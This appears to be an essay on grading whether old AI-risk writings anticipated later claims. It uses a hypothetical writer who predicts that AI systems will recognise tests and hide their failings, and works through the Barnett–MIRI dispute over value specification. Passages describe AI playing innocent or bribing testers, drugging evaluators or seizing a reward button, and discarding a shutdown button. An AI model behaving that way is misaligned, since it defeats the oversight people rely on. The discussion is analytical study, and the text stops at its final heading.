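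The system can then expect the same score whether or not anyone presses the button, so it has no reason to interfere, but it also has no reason to keep the button. It will approve a software update that deletes the button as dead code, or build helpers that ignore it. Soares wouldn't have needed this analysis if he had only wanted to predict that the floor would get wet. Bensinger also said that he now preferred the example of putting a strawberry on a plate, which Soares mentions in a note.

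Comments from the time show how readers who shared the author's vocabulary understood the words. In 2010 one reader objected to the tagline, saying that decades earlier people would have said the same about playing good chess just as eagerly, and would almost certainly have been wrong. Others replied that "understanding" implies a much deeper model than "playing" does, or even general intelligence. They were arguing about how hard language is, and none of them read the tagline as being about whether machines would share human values. If "understanding" meant general intelligence, it is also harder to say when a machine first understood a sentence.

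But readers can misunderstand an author or be unsure what the author meant. In *How likely the AI that knows it's evil?*, a LessWrong user wonders whether they took one of Yudkowsky's stories "a bit too seriously". The user suggests that Yudkowsky may really think the hard part is getting an AI to understand a command like "make us happy", because people will have to give the AI its commands before it can understand them. The post is weak evidence of what Yudkowsky meant, but it shows that an attentive reader could be unsure, so neither side should call his meaning obvious.

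An author's later explanation is the hardest evidence to weigh. Skinner held that we can't say people meant something if they could never have accepted it as a correct description of what they meant. He also allowed that an observer can sometimes give a better account of people's behaviour than they can. Bensinger wrote that he wasn't sure the question of when a neural network might fill a bucket had ever occurred to anyone at MIRI. He is well placed to know, and an outsider can't easily contradict him.

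But what people had in mind can differ from what they told their audience. If Soares's words, read in context, made a claim, a later statement that he didn't intend it shows at most that he expressed himself badly. Bensinger was also defending his own side several years after the talk, when memories may have shifted.

Later testimony deserves more weight if it explains parts of the old text that the critic's reading does not, as the toy-problem explanation does for the button, or if it is awkward for the person giving it. Barnett quotes Bensinger as saying that he and Yudkowsky "didn't predict" that AI would handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, before it could match humans in general science. Bensinger called this an update to some of their models. He had no reason to invent it, and it is better evidence than "Well said" of the order in which they expected abilities to arrive.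 But it is still Bensinger's report of what Yudkowsky expected, so a critic who wants to hold Yudkowsky to it should look for something Yudkowsky wrote.

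## Grading how far an old text anticipated a later claim

Once readers know what an old passage meant, they still have to decide how close it comes to the later claim. In 1916 the mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead told a scientific meeting that "Everything of importance has been said before by somebody who did not discover it." He was talking about Aristotle and later logicians, who had come very near to the idea of a logical variable without grasping it. Molinsky, in *Quotations in Context*, went back to the speech and found Whitehead meant that the first person to say something has rarely understood it fully. That is almost the opposite of how people sometimes use the line, which is to describe discoveries named after the wrong person.

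When a defender of the AI risk argument finds an old sentence that resembles a current claim, the earlier writer may only have come close to making that claim. The labels "said it" and "didn't say it" are too crude for such cases.

### Six grades

Suppose a writer called Hale has warned about AI for years. By 2026, AI systems are passing their safety tests, and critics say this counts against the warnings. Hale answers that dangerous systems will pass because they can tell when someone is testing them, and adds, "I said so in 2012." Here are six things Hale might have written in 2012. The scale is this reference's own, and another careful person might draw the lines elsewhere.

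| Grade | What Hale might have written in 2012 |
|---|---|
| Absent | "Cheaper computers will bring powerful AI sooner than most people expect." |
| Compatible but unstated | "Nobody should release a powerful system without testing it for years." |
| Mentioned in passing | "In a test it might break out, bribe the tester, play innocent, or just crash." |
| Stated as a condition or exception | "Thorough testing will show whether a system is safe, unless the system can tell that it is in a test." |
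| Used as a load-bearing premise | "A powerful system will know when we are testing it and will behave until we stop. So our tests can't reveal the danger, and I expect a disaster." |
| Stated with an observation it rules out | The same passage, followed by: "If these systems behave just as well when we have convinced them that nobody is watching, I am wrong." |

The remark about testing for years fits Hale's later claim, but someone who trusted tests completely could have written it too. The list of possibilities shows that Hale had thought of a system playing innocent, but Hale didn't call this any likelier than a crash. In the sentence with "unless", Hale claims that tests will fail if a system recognises them, but doesn't say that any system will recognise them.

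The last two passages support the word "anticipated". The exception supports it only for the limited claim, and the passing mention supports at most "Hale had thought of this". If Hale wrote the sentence with "unless" and now says that tests are useless, Hale has revised the argument and not just changed its emphasis, because Hale has also dropped the sentence's main point, that thorough testing works.

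The scale measures both how much Hale relied on the claim and how clearly Hale said what would refute it. The two usually go together, but an author can make a precise prediction in an aside, and a reader should then record both facts instead of assigning the passage to one row. The scale also has no row for a passage that contradicts the later claim, such as "Any system that passes a year of tests is safe." Such a passage belongs in a separate column because it would count against Hale more than silence would.

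### When an old text implies a claim

A claim also counts as anticipated if the old texts clearly implied it, which gives defenders a lot of room to overstate what the texts implied. US patent examiners face a similar problem when an older document seems to contain an invention without describing it. *Requirements of Rejection Based on Inherency; Burden of Proof* (2024), part of the US Patent and Trademark Office's manual for examiners, says the missing feature must follow necessarily from what the document describes. It isn't enough that the feature may be present, and the examiner has to support the finding with facts or technical reasoning. One court wrote that "an invitation to investigate is not an inherent disclosure", so a document that describes a broad class of possibilities doesn't automatically disclose every member of the class.

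By this standard, "these machines will surprise us" doesn't anticipate any particular surprise. But suppose Hale wrote in 2012 that a powerful system would hide anything that might get it switched off, and in the next paragraph that developers would switch off any system that failed a test. It follows that the system will try to hide its failings during tests, even though Hale never combined the two claims.

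Patent law is also more generous because a feature can count as anticipated even if nobody knew about it at the time. In one case, inventors claimed a corrosion-resistant titanium alloy. A Russian article had already described an alloy with molybdenum and nickel in the claimed proportions, without mentioning corrosion. The court ruled that the article anticipated the claim, because the same alloy must have the same properties.

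That doesn't work for foresight, though it makes sense for metals, which resist corrosion whether or not anyone has noticed. If Hale's 2026 claim follows from the 2012 texts by ten steps that nobody had worked through, Hale can't consistently deny the claim but didn't anticipate it either. To count as anticipated, the claim has to follow in few enough steps that an attentive reader in 2012 would have drawn it.

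### Testing whether a premise was load-bearing

One can test whether an argument depended on a premise by removing the premise, rebuilding the argument from what is left, and checking whether it still supports the conclusion with the confidence its author gave it. The rebuilt argument may use only what the author had written by then.

Deleting a premise means no longer assuming that it is true. The effect depends on how likely the conclusion is if the premise is false, or if nobody knows whether it is true. Leaving the premise's probability out of the calculation doesn't measure this. Anyone who drops one of Carlsmith's six premises and multiplies the other five probabilities will get a higher risk than before, which would make the argument look stronger without the premise.

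Suppose Hale gives a 95% chance of catastrophe and is 96% sure that dangerous systems will recognise tests. If they do, Hale thinks catastrophe is 98% likely. If they don't, testing will catch most of the dangerous systems, and the chance is 30%. These figures fit together:

$$0.96 \times 0.98 + 0.04 \times 0.30 \approx 0.95$$

If the premise turns out to be false, the chance of catastrophe falls to 30%. If it is as likely to be true as false, the chance is 64%. Hale therefore needs the premise to justify near-certainty of catastrophe, but not to justify thinking the risk is serious. A critic who says Hale's 95% depended on the premise and a defender who says Hale's reasons for worrying never did are both right, and they will keep contradicting each other until one of them says which conclusion they mean. The same problem arises when someone moves between MIRI's "upward of 90%" and Carlsmith's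 original 5%, because the higher figure may need premises that the lower one doesn't.

The deletion test can also miss a premise when another premise supports the same conclusion. If Hale had argued that tests won't help because systems will recognise them and because companies will skip them, deleting either reason alone might change very little, so a reader should delete both together.

The philosopher Jarrett Leplin proposed something similar for scientific theories in 1997. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), he asked whether a minimal reconstruction of the reasoning behind a theory has to mention a particular result. A reconstruction is minimal if weakening or simplifying its premises would break the deduction. Richard Healey objected that the weakest possible premises may always mention the result somewhere, as one half of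 an "either/or" statement.

Defenders can also use "or" to cheat on the deletion test. They can replace "systems will recognise our tests" with "systems will recognise our tests, or something else will make the tests useless", and then say that Hale never needed the original premise. The new premise is weaker, and the conclusion still follows. But the reconstruction is fair only if Hale had given some reason in 2012 to expect that something else would make the tests useless.

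### Evidence that nobody used to build the theory

Popper and Lakatos gave special credit to theories that predict unknown facts. If only unknown facts counted, general relativity would get little credit for explaining the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for decades. In 1973 Elie Zahar suggested asking instead whether the theorist had used the fact to build the theory. Einstein knew about the anomaly, but in Zahar's account he didn't use it to construct general relativity. Philosophers call evidence *use-novel* for a theory if nobody built the theory to fit it. Use-novel evidence supports a theory more than evidence the theorist used to build it.

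John Worrall, who developed the idea, gives the example of planets that seem to stop and move backwards across the sky. In Copernicus's theory, this follows because we watch the other planets from a moving Earth, which sometimes overtakes them. Ptolemy put the Earth at the centre and had to add an extra circle to a planet's path, then adjust it to match what astronomers saw. Both theories fit the observations, but the observations are much better evidence for Copernicus.

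In Worrall's other standard example, light from a sodium lamp passes through two slits and makes a pattern of bright and dark bands. The wave theory of light doesn't specify the wavelength of sodium light, so physicists can calculate it from the pattern. The theory completed with that value then fits the pattern, but the fit gives no new reason to believe that light is a wave. It supports the completed theory only if there is already independent evidence for waves.

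A theory on which AI becomes dangerous above some level of ability has a similar gap. Suppose its defenders move the dangerous level to just above each new model once they learn that it is harmless. The harmless models will always fit the theory because the defenders used them to choose the level, so those models are no evidence that such a level exists.

The result of a use-novelty test is less obvious when an author wrote a claim down early but drew attention to it only after the evidence appeared. Suppose Hale's only relevant passage from 2012 is the list in which a system might break out, bribe the tester, play innocent or crash. Hale can't have written the list to fit test results from 2026, but may have used those results to choose one of the four possibilities.

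The philosopher Eric Barnes thinks it matters less how someone arrived at a theory than what evidence they had relied on when they publicly endorsed it. He also thinks that the more strongly someone endorses a theory, the more strongly they predict its consequences. By this standard Hale's list predicted almost nothing, while the passage whose argument depended on the idea would have been a real prediction. A reader should therefore note both when Hale first wrote the idea down and when Hale first relied on it. The first date can show that Hale didn't invent the idea in response to the evidence, but Hale gets credit for predicting only evidence that came after the second.

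Evidence that fits a claim may add little support, even if an author endorsed the claim early. Error Statistics (2011), a blog by the philosopher Deborah Mayo, distinguishes three senses of a novel fact: nobody knew it, the available hypotheses didn't already predict it, or nobody used it to construct the new hypothesis (use-novelty). The fact that a system passed its safety tests could be use-novel for Hale's theory, but people who think the system is safe also expected it to pass. Mayo thinks a hypothesis gains support by passing a severe test, one it would probably have failed if it were false. A severe test of Hale's theory might be to convince a system that nobody is watching and see whether it behaves worse.

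### Does timing matter at all?

The main objection is that an argument's date doesn't affect whether its conclusion follows from its premises. If Hale had published the same argument in 2012 and in 2026, it is hard to see how any evidence could support one copy more than the other. In 1843 John Stuart Mill wrote that successful predictions were good for impressing "the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1921 that their special virtue was "altogether imaginary". He thought they seemed special because someone who proposes a hypothesis in advance usually has other reasons for believing it.

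Evidence can also support a claim that somebody built from it. Mayo gives the example of a teacher who averages a class's test scores. The claim about the average comes entirely from the scores, and they support it about as well as anything could.

Most philosophers who still favour predictions reply that timing matters as a sign of something else. Patrick Maher imagined two people who each list the results of 100 coin tosses. One watches the first 99 tosses, writes down the results, which look random, and adds that the last toss will be heads. The other writes an identical list before the first toss and gets the first 99 right. Nearly everyone would put more trust in the second person's guess about the last toss. The chance of getting 99 tosses right by luck is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so that person probably has some method.

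But Marc Lange pointed out that the difference almost disappears if the first 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. Everyone can then see the pattern, so it hardly matters who wrote it down first. Worrall goes further in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, denying that the order of theory and evidence matters in itself. He also thinks the correct part of Maher's view is a less well-formulated version of his own.

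Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober take a middle position. They worry about overfitting, which means matching a theory so closely to the data that it also fits the random errors. Readers learn something more from how two theories were made only if they can't compare the theories directly. In that case, a successful prediction is a sign that the theorist didn't overfit.

Anyone can read the premises of the AI risk argument, but it is much harder to see how many versions an author tried, or how much freedom a phrase like "sufficiently capable" leaves for adjusting the argument. An early date is useful evidence about this hidden tailoring, but it doesn't change how good the argument is. The objection also doesn't apply to Hale's claim "I said so in 2012", which is about a date and is either true or false.

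### Matches by chance

In a large enough body of writing, some sentences will seem prescient by luck. Leslie Kish discussed a similar problem in 1959, using a study that compared many childhood experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting. The researchers found several high correlations, but they had compared so many pairs that chance alone would probably have produced some. The general principle is that "[w]ith a large enough sample, any outrageous thing is likely to happen", which MathWorld's *Law of Truly Large Numbers* credits to Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller.

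Suppose Hale wrote 1,000 posts, and each has a 0.2% chance of containing a sentence that will later look like an anticipation of the disputed claim. If the posts are independent, the chance of finding at least one such sentence is:

$$1 - (1 - 0.002)^{1000} \approx 0.86$$

Someone who searches every post has about an 86% chance of finding a match and about a 59% chance of finding two or more. If the searcher had chosen ten essays in advance, the chance of any match would be about 2%.

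The result depends heavily on the 0.2% rate. At 0.02%, the chance of at least one match in 1,000 posts is about 18%, and at 1% it is almost 100%. The rate will be higher for a vague claim, or for a searcher who accepts loose matches. Posts by one author also aren't independent, and if the lucky matches cluster in a few long lists of possibilities, the chance of finding at least one is lower than the formula gives.

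One way to estimate the rate is to search for decoy claims too. Someone who doesn't know which claim Hale now makes could search the 1,000 posts for five about equally specific claims about AI, four of which are decoys that Hale never adopted. If the searcher finds about two matches for each decoy, then 0.2% is a reasonable estimate, and two matches for the real claim are about what chance would produce.

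A sentence that matches a later claim by luck still refutes the charge that Hale never mentioned the idea, but it doesn't show that Hale foresaw that claim. Luck also helps critics, since 1,000 posts will probably also contain something that looks foolish in hindsight.

### What one passage is worth

Suppose that a reader chose Hale's longest essay before searching, and found a passage in it saying that a system might behave well only during tests. The reader wants to know whether this was one of Hale's main premises or whether Hale was only listing possibilities. Say the essay would contain such a passage with probability 0.8 if the claim was a main premise, and 0.3 if Hale was listing possibilities. The passage is then 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7, times as likely on the first explanation. This number is called the likelihood ratio. A reader who started out thinking the two explanations equally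 likely should now give the first a probability of:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3} \approx 0.73$$

If the essay contains no such passage, the probability falls to about 22% under the same assumptions. Its absence has to count against Hale for any reader who would have treated the passage as evidence in Hale's favour.

These numbers come mostly from judgement, but they can be checked. A reader can estimate the 0.8 by taking essays whose main premises nobody disputes and counting how many state a given premise at least that clearly, and the 0.3 by doing the same with essays that survey possibilities. Ten essays of each kind would give only rough estimates, but better ones than a guess made after reading Hale.

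The table keeps the 0.8 fixed and shows how much the other two assumptions matter.

| Probability before reading the essay | If a list would include the passage with probability 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 40% | 25% |
| 50% | 89% | 73% | 57% |
| 80% | 97% | 91% | 84% |

A sceptic and a sympathiser can therefore read the same passage, agree on its likelihood ratio, and still end up at 40% and 91%. They should at least be able to agree on how far the passage should move them. A second passage with the same ratio would raise 73% to about 88%, but only if it is independent evidence. If Hale pasted the same paragraph into two posts, the second copy adds almost nothing.

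The calculation changes if the passage was the best a defender could find in all 1,000 posts. If the claim was a main premise, the defender would almost certainly have found something. But if Hale was only listing possibilities, the defender would still have had an 86% chance of finding something by luck. The likelihood ratio falls from 2.7 to about 1.2, which raises even odds only to 54%. Before giving a quotation any weight, a reader should ask how many pages somebody searched to find it.

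### Signs of a biased grading

Knowing what happened later makes it hard to grade an old text fairly. *Patently Non-Obvious* (Mandel, 2006) tested this with decisions about whether an invention had been obvious before anyone made it. Mandel found that hindsight distorted the decisions more than people had expected, and that jury instructions warning about the bias didn't help. According to 271 Patent Blog (2006), the only approach that substantially reduced the bias was to start with the earlier work and the problem to be solved, instead of the invention. The equivalent here is to have someone summarise Hale's 2012 essay, including what it claims about testing, before they learn what Hale says now.

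A search log that contains only passages supporting the verdict is a warning sign, and a reader can often tell from the search terms whether the grader looked for any others. A grader who searched Hale's posts for "pretend" and "deceive", but never for "passed the test" or "proved safe", wasn't looking for places where Hale trusted tests.

It is harder to catch a grader who raised a grade because the claim came true. The best check is to imagine a different outcome and see whether the passage would still get the same grade. If AI systems had started bribing their testers, for example, Hale's defenders would now be quoting the same list.

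## Worked case: did MIRI say human values would be hard to specify?

On 5 October 2023, Matthew Barnett posted *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* on LessWrong. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that March, and Barnett argued that GPT-4's good behaviour should convince Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger that making AI safe is easier than they had thought. All three replied that he had misread them, and Yudkowsky was still arguing with him about it a year later.

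The charge is specific enough to check. It is that three named people used to claim human values would be hard to specify, that GPT-4 is evidence against this, and that they now claim they only ever expected trouble in making AI care about those values. The last part is the weakest, because Barnett wasn't sure the three were making that claim. He relied on a remark by Soares, who didn't recall people arguing that humanity would be completely foreign to an AI. Soares's impression was that they had expected an AI to read Wikipedia, look at some humans and work out what it needed to know, and that "the hard bit is in making it care".

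### Three claims that people run together

1. AI would not understand what humans value.
2. It would be hard to obtain an explicit, usable statement of what humans value, such as a function that takes any outcome and says how good it is.
3. AI would not care about what humans value.

Understanding someone's wishes, caring about them, and being a reliable source on them are different things. A con artist understands his victim's wishes very well but doesn't care about them, and nobody could rely on him to state them because he might lie.

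Barnett faults MIRI only over the second claim. He wrote that MIRI never thought the problem was getting AI to understand human values, and that its writers had generally expected extra difficulty in getting AI to care about them. But he remembered them heavily emphasising value specification, the problem of producing the function in the second claim. His standard was the judgement of an ordinary person, and he thought GPT-4 was close to meeting it, since anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and get a reasonable answer. He expected that people could soon use such answers as the function, though this wouldn't make an AI care about maximising it.

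### What MIRI's writers published from 2007 to 2017

The oldest text in the dispute is Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, which first appeared on 24 November 2007, according to MinibearRex (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine having an elderly mother in a burning building and an "Outcome Pump", a small time machine that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. The pump has no mind and can't take instructions in English, so the reader holds up a photograph of the mother, lets the pump's scanners pick out her body, and sets it to reset less often the further she gets from the centre of the building.

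In Yudkowsky's example, the gas main explodes and throws her body into the sky. If the reader forbids explosions, she falls out of a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky then lists other things the reader cares about, including burns, trauma and the family dog, and concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

The post's argument therefore depends on the second claim. The post doesn't address the first, because a pump without a mind can't misunderstand anyone. On the third, Yudkowsky wrote that a safe genie must share the values behind the wish, but he didn't say how hard it would be to build one. He also used an ordinary standard. He wrote of a finite message that would describe "all the judgments you would make", which Barnett took to mean judgements already in the reader's brain, and Bensinger agreed.

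Yudkowsky's next important text, the August 2008 post "Magical Categories", answered Bill Hibbard. In 2001 Hibbard had suggested that simple machines could learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and that engineers could then build the result into more powerful machines as their goal. Yudkowsky objected that a powerful AI with this goal might fill the universe with tiny smiling faces. He said the real problem was "transmitting category boundaries", such as the boundary of "good", that no training data could fully settle because people haven't imagined most of the borderline cases the future could contain.

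This text comes closest of all the old ones to Barnett's subject. Hibbard wanted to learn a function from human examples and make it an AI's goal, and Yudkowsky said the function would fail in cases unlike the examples. GPT-4 answers ordinary questions well, but that doesn't show Yudkowsky was wrong about cases unlike the examples.

In the comments on the same post, Yudkowsky rejected the first claim. He wrote that a "moderately strong" unfriendly AI would naturally group together whatever some people approve of, in contrast to whatever would provoke a nuclear attack on it before its nanotechnology was ready.

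Bensinger's essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care" followed in September 2013. Its argument depends on the second claim as well as the third, though the title sounds like only the third. Programmers write an early AI's utility function, the score it tries to maximise, before they fully understand human values. The AI later becomes clever enough to understand them, but it keeps pursuing the function it was given. Telling it to adopt our values once it understands them doesn't help, because the programmers would have to put that instruction into code too. Barnett pointed out that this genie cares very much about its orders, but not about what people meant by them.

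Bensinger accepted this reading in 2023. He also thought some of the essay was false or confusing, since it seemed to assume that someone could give an AI a hand-written utility function. He had posted the essay before he worked at MIRI, so it is evidence of his own views in 2013 rather than of MIRI's claims.

In his paper on value learning, which Barnett dates to 2016, Soares wrote that extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". Barnett cited this sentence for the second claim. Bensinger quoted the rest of the paragraph, which is about a more specific problem. If an AI has a detailed model of a person, its programmers must find the part of the model that represents the person's preferences, connect it to the AI's own goals, and make sure the connection survives as the model changes.

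The paper illustrates this with a system that is supposed to make diamonds and recognises them by their carbon atoms. The system then learns nuclear physics and gets better at predicting the world, but its new model is built from protons, neutrons and electrons, with no atoms as basic objects. It can no longer find any carbon, so it stops preferring one likely outcome to another. Bensinger is right that a chatbot that answers moral questions doesn't solve this problem. But Soares also wrote that one kind of value learning "requires the construction of an outcome-classifier from value-labeled training data", so a function for sorting good outcomes from bad ones was one of the things he thought needed to be built.

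MIRI's technical agenda is the best evidence of the institute's own position. Bensinger dates the first version to 2014. The version Barnett quotes cites a work from 2017, so at least some of its wording is later. It takes up all three claims in a few paragraphs:

- An AI clever enough to work out its makers' goals is not enough. People know that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction, and they use contraception anyway. Developers must somehow build the system to pursue the intended goals.
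- Writing out the operators' full intentions in a form a machine can read is "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks".
- Nobody can program a rule that recognises cats in pictures, but a system can learn to recognise them from examples. In the same way, an AI might learn values from training data.

Bensinger's quotation stops after the contraception example, just before the passage that best supports Barnett. Barnett quotes all of it, including the comparison with cats, which weakens his case. MIRI had said that people couldn't write human values down but that a machine might learn them. A machine that learned to make moral judgements from human text roughly fits that description.

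Barnett's strongest evidence comes from the reference site Arbital. The page on value identification, MIRI's other name for value specification, calls the complexity of human value a central foreseen difficulty. A second page says that building a nice AI might not be especially hard if the right thing were very simple to encode, but that it is hard because "niceness requires a lot of work to specify". A third page says the ideal would be a function that takes a physical description of the universe and returns its true value, and that this "probably solves the whole problem". It adds that, as of 2017, critics had immediately shot down every formal proposal for a related function.

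Barnett also found an Arbital page about AI systems built for one limited task. According to the page, describing "cure cancer" well enough that the system wouldn't kill patients or cause other damage might be simpler than describing everything humans value, but it would be "still difficult". The page matters because it applies the second claim to the kind of task people now give to language models.

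| Text | AI would not understand | Values hard to specify | AI would not care |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, 2007 | Not discussed | Load-bearing premise | A safe genie must share our values |
| Answer to Hibbard, 2008 | Denied in the comments | Load-bearing premise, even with training examples | Implied |
| "The genie knows, but doesn't care", 2013 | Denied | Load-bearing premise | Load-bearing premise |
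| Soares on value learning, 2016 | Denied | Load-bearing premise | Load-bearing premise |
| Technical agenda, 2014 to 2017 | Denied | Nearly impossible by hand, perhaps possible by learning | Load-bearing premise |
| Arbital, about 2015 to 2017 | Denied for superintelligence | Load-bearing premise | Not the subject of these pages |

Nobody in the dispute published a search log, so these texts aren't a complete corpus. But Barnett and Bensinger both knew the material well and were looking for evidence on opposite sides. People have had several years to find a passage that would have settled the matter for either of them.

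### The replies

Yudkowsky answered that he had not thought at any time since 1996 that a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what humans approve of. He distinguishes what an AI believes from what it prefers. He says complicated human values are a problem because so much information has to get into the AI's preferences, and that MIRI was "always in every instance" talking about that. In his view, good predictions help only as much as smooth ball bearings would help someone build a perpetual motion machine.

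Barnett correctly replied that Yudkowsky was refuting the first claim, which Barnett had said more than once he wasn't attributing to anyone. Yudkowsky's division into beliefs and preferences also leaves out what Barnett was asking about, a statement of human values that people can consult from outside and use to train an AI. Yudkowsky's reply is therefore good evidence that he never made the first claim and had long made the third, but it barely addresses the second.

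Yudkowsky explained his old post again in early 2024, saying its point was how much information has to get into a machine's preferences. He put the amount at perhaps 13,333 bits, or that many yes-or-no answers, and thought any number between a hundred and a billion would leave roughly the same problem. The post left open how hard it would be to get the answers in, including the possibility that people might simply type them in.

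He might think so because an AI that ended up with random preferences would have one chance in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, of getting even a hundred bits right. Another participant concluded that the argument doesn't require human values to be very complex, since even fairly simple ones would be lost if nobody could steer the AI's preferences.

Barnett accepted another commenter's summary of his answer to this, which was that programmers don't have to put all those bits in by hand, because they can write a very short piece of code that asks GPT what is good. Bensinger replied that code for dialling a random phone number and asking whoever answers would be just as short, and that nobody thinks this makes AI safe. Since people could always consult a human, he asked what they gained by consulting a machine.

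This is a strong objection to Barnett's wording, since humans have always been a source of judgements "about as good as" a human's. But a person on the phone is slow, knows little about the situation, and can't score millions of outcomes while an AI is in training. Barnett had that use in mind, since he wrote that solving value specification is basically what developers need for a good reward model, the part of a training process that scores how well an AI has done.

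Another commenter raised a problem with the short code. As an AI's picture of the world improves, anything in it becomes easier to point to, including goals nobody wants. GPT-4's moral answers don't show that human values have become easier to point to than the alternatives, which is the comparison that matters.

Soares said he had always meant that it was hard to get an AI to act on human values in particular, and cited his paper's abstract as evidence that this wasn't hindsight. He put choosing "something worth optimizing for" at less than 20% of the problem. He also didn't think that GPT-4, or an ordinary person, could directly pick out a goal that would stay good when a superintelligence pursued it. Careful people might do it indirectly, for example by telling the AI to work out what humans would want after more thought. As a partial test, he suggested training a model only on text from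 1990 or earlier, asking it what superintelligent machines should do, and seeing whether it came up with an indirect scheme by itself.

Bensinger replied to Barnett's quotations one by one, and his replies contain the most useful admissions on MIRI's side. He wrote that in 2014 MIRI had reluctantly chosen "value specification" as its name for whatever remained of the problem once someone could reliably make an AI maximise diamonds. He said MIRI considered this "a smallish but nontrivial part" of the problem, and he suspected that its use of the term had been needlessly confusing. When Barnett explained that he meant an explicit function with roughly human judgement, Bensinger answered that he didn't think MIRI had ever considered that an important part of the problem.

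Lauro Langosco defended MIRI more simply. He said that the central problem had always been how to get an AI to care, and cited Yudkowsky's 2007 sentence about a genie that shares our values. He thought that if a supposed solution to value specification didn't help with that, Barnett had probably misunderstood the term. Barnett answered that a genie could share our values only if people both specified those values and got the genie to adopt them.

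### What they expected before superintelligence

A commenter called gallabytes thought both sides were arguing about the wrong period. Everyone agreed that Yudkowsky had expected a superintelligence to understand people. But gallabytes said Yudkowsky had also "very clearly" thought that AI systems wouldn't understand human concepts until they were superintelligent, or very slightly before, and that this was a major part of the problem.

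The timing would explain why people who never made the first claim could still think human values were so hard to specify. If the only machine that understands those values can already overpower us, nobody can safely use it to specify them. A later reviewer of Barnett's post remembered believing this in 2007 and thought others on LessWrong had believed it too.

The old texts support the timing better than they support the words "a major part of the problem". The AI in Yudkowsky's 2008 comment understands human approval before it takes over, but it is already hostile and building nanotechnology. The "Well said" exchange of 2010 supports the same reading. Yudkowsky confirmed the failed forecast himself in his 2023 reply to Barnett, where he wrote, "We did not expect GPT-4 to happen". The evidence for it therefore doesn't depend on Bensinger's concession that machines mastered language sooner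 than the two of them had predicted.

It is less clear that the forecast mattered to the argument. Bensinger was fairly sure that Yudkowsky in 2008 would not have been much comforted to hear that machines would master language years before superintelligence, and he asked how, concretely, this would help. Gallabytes suggested making AI systems think out loud in text that people can read. That is a real benefit, and an argument about machines that couldn't talk would not have accounted for it.

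### Two meanings of "human values"

Another commenter read the whole thread and suspected that the two sides meant different things by "human values". On this reading, Barnett and most of the commenters meant what people say when asked what they value or would do. MIRI meant something closer to coherent extrapolated volition, which is what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. GPT-4 can supply the first, but working out the second might take as much original thought as new science.

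This fits Yudkowsky's answer to Hibbard, where he wrote that people would need full moral arguments to settle the unimagined cases. It doesn't fit the burning building, because nobody needs more moral reflection to know that they don't want their mother blown up. It also doesn't fit Yudkowsky's more recent writing very well. In his 2022 post "A List of Lethalities", he said he wasn't asking for perfect alignment with human values, and that current methods couldn't even be relied on to produce an AI that doesn't kill everyone.

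Barnett asked why MIRI had told stories about brooms and cauldrons if the difficulty was superhuman moral judgement. Bensinger didn't think that was the difficulty. He guessed that an AI that accepts correction would need fewer bits to specify its goals than one that behaves like a trustworthy human, and far fewer than one that follows our extrapolated volition. But he thought even the AI that accepts correction would need many bits, and that developers can't safely produce training examples of a superintelligence choosing not to destroy the world. The two meanings explain some of the confusion, but at least one of MIRI's writers would still disagree with Barnett even if everyone used the ordinary meaning.

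### How both sides' texts changed

Barnett's post has changed since MIRI's writers answered it. It now opens with a warning that he is not saying MIRI thought AI wouldn't understand human values. He also told a commenter that he had later added the paragraph explaining that an AI which merely understands our values might lie or stay silent. That paragraph closely matches a comment he had written to Bensinger, who thanked him for the clarification. Barnett said the version his critics saw already contained a paragraph making essentially the same point. This seems to be true, since Bensinger quotes part of that earlier paragraph.

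Bensinger's quotations show another change in Barnett's text. In the version Bensinger copied, Barnett says he means that GPT-4 is good at distinguishing valuable outcomes from others when asked. The current version first says that GPT-4 "literally executes your intended instructions in practice". Judging outcomes well is relevant to the second claim, but carrying out instructions as intended comes close to the third, because an AI that reliably does so behaves much as if it cared.

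About a year after the post, Barnett wrote that he hadn't changed his mind about its content but had been careless with his language. He restated his main point as a criticism of people who thought about AI safety around 2015, particularly on LessWrong. He said they had expected developers to give an AI a specific goal, which it would follow rigidly to a disastrous extreme, whereas language models usually do what people mean. He acknowledged that this was not identical to the original post. The new claim is about a community rather than three people, and about what models do rather than how well they judge. It is easier to understand than the original charge, but a quotation from Soares can no longer prove or refute it.

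In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to the top of an old post, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, saying that people were misrepresenting it as proof that MIRI had expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding human values. He wrote that the example is "not about an Artificial Intelligence literally at all", and that the point concerns how much information is needed to describe what a superintelligence should want. A copy of the post on another site opens without the note.

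One reviewer found it implausible to deny that the post is a parable about AI. Another complained that people who defend Yudkowsky's old posts, including Yudkowsky, offer denials instead of evidence. That reviewer also thought that someone who read the posts in 2024 would know them better than someone who remembered them from 2008.

The note is right about the pump and about the first claim. Bensinger also points to a 2011 paper in which Yudkowsky used the same example and said explicitly that the problem was the utility function. The paper is better evidence than the note because he wrote it long before GPT-4. But people had been reading the post as a lesson about AI. In 2011 a reader who thought the danger was misunderstanding proposed applying it to AI development by teaching psychology to an AI before asking it for anything. Rational Animations' video *The hidden complexity of wishes*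 (2023) came out eight days before Barnett's post. According to its description, it shows why specifying our values to a powerful optimiser is far harder than it seems. That is the second claim, and it is the natural reading of the post.

When Barnett replied to the note in late 2024, Yudkowsky gave a shorter account of the post. He said it shows that you can't specify what you want by "putting crisp physical predicates on reality". Barnett didn't dispute that. Yudkowsky also wrote that a perfect black box for evaluating outcomes might simplify some approaches, but those would still be too hard because nobody knows how to point an AI at anything. If the box were a person pressing a button, the AI might learn to drug the person or seize the button. Barnett thought developers could probably keep control of whatever judged the outcomes, partly because evaluating work is easier than producing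 it.

### Grades and verdict

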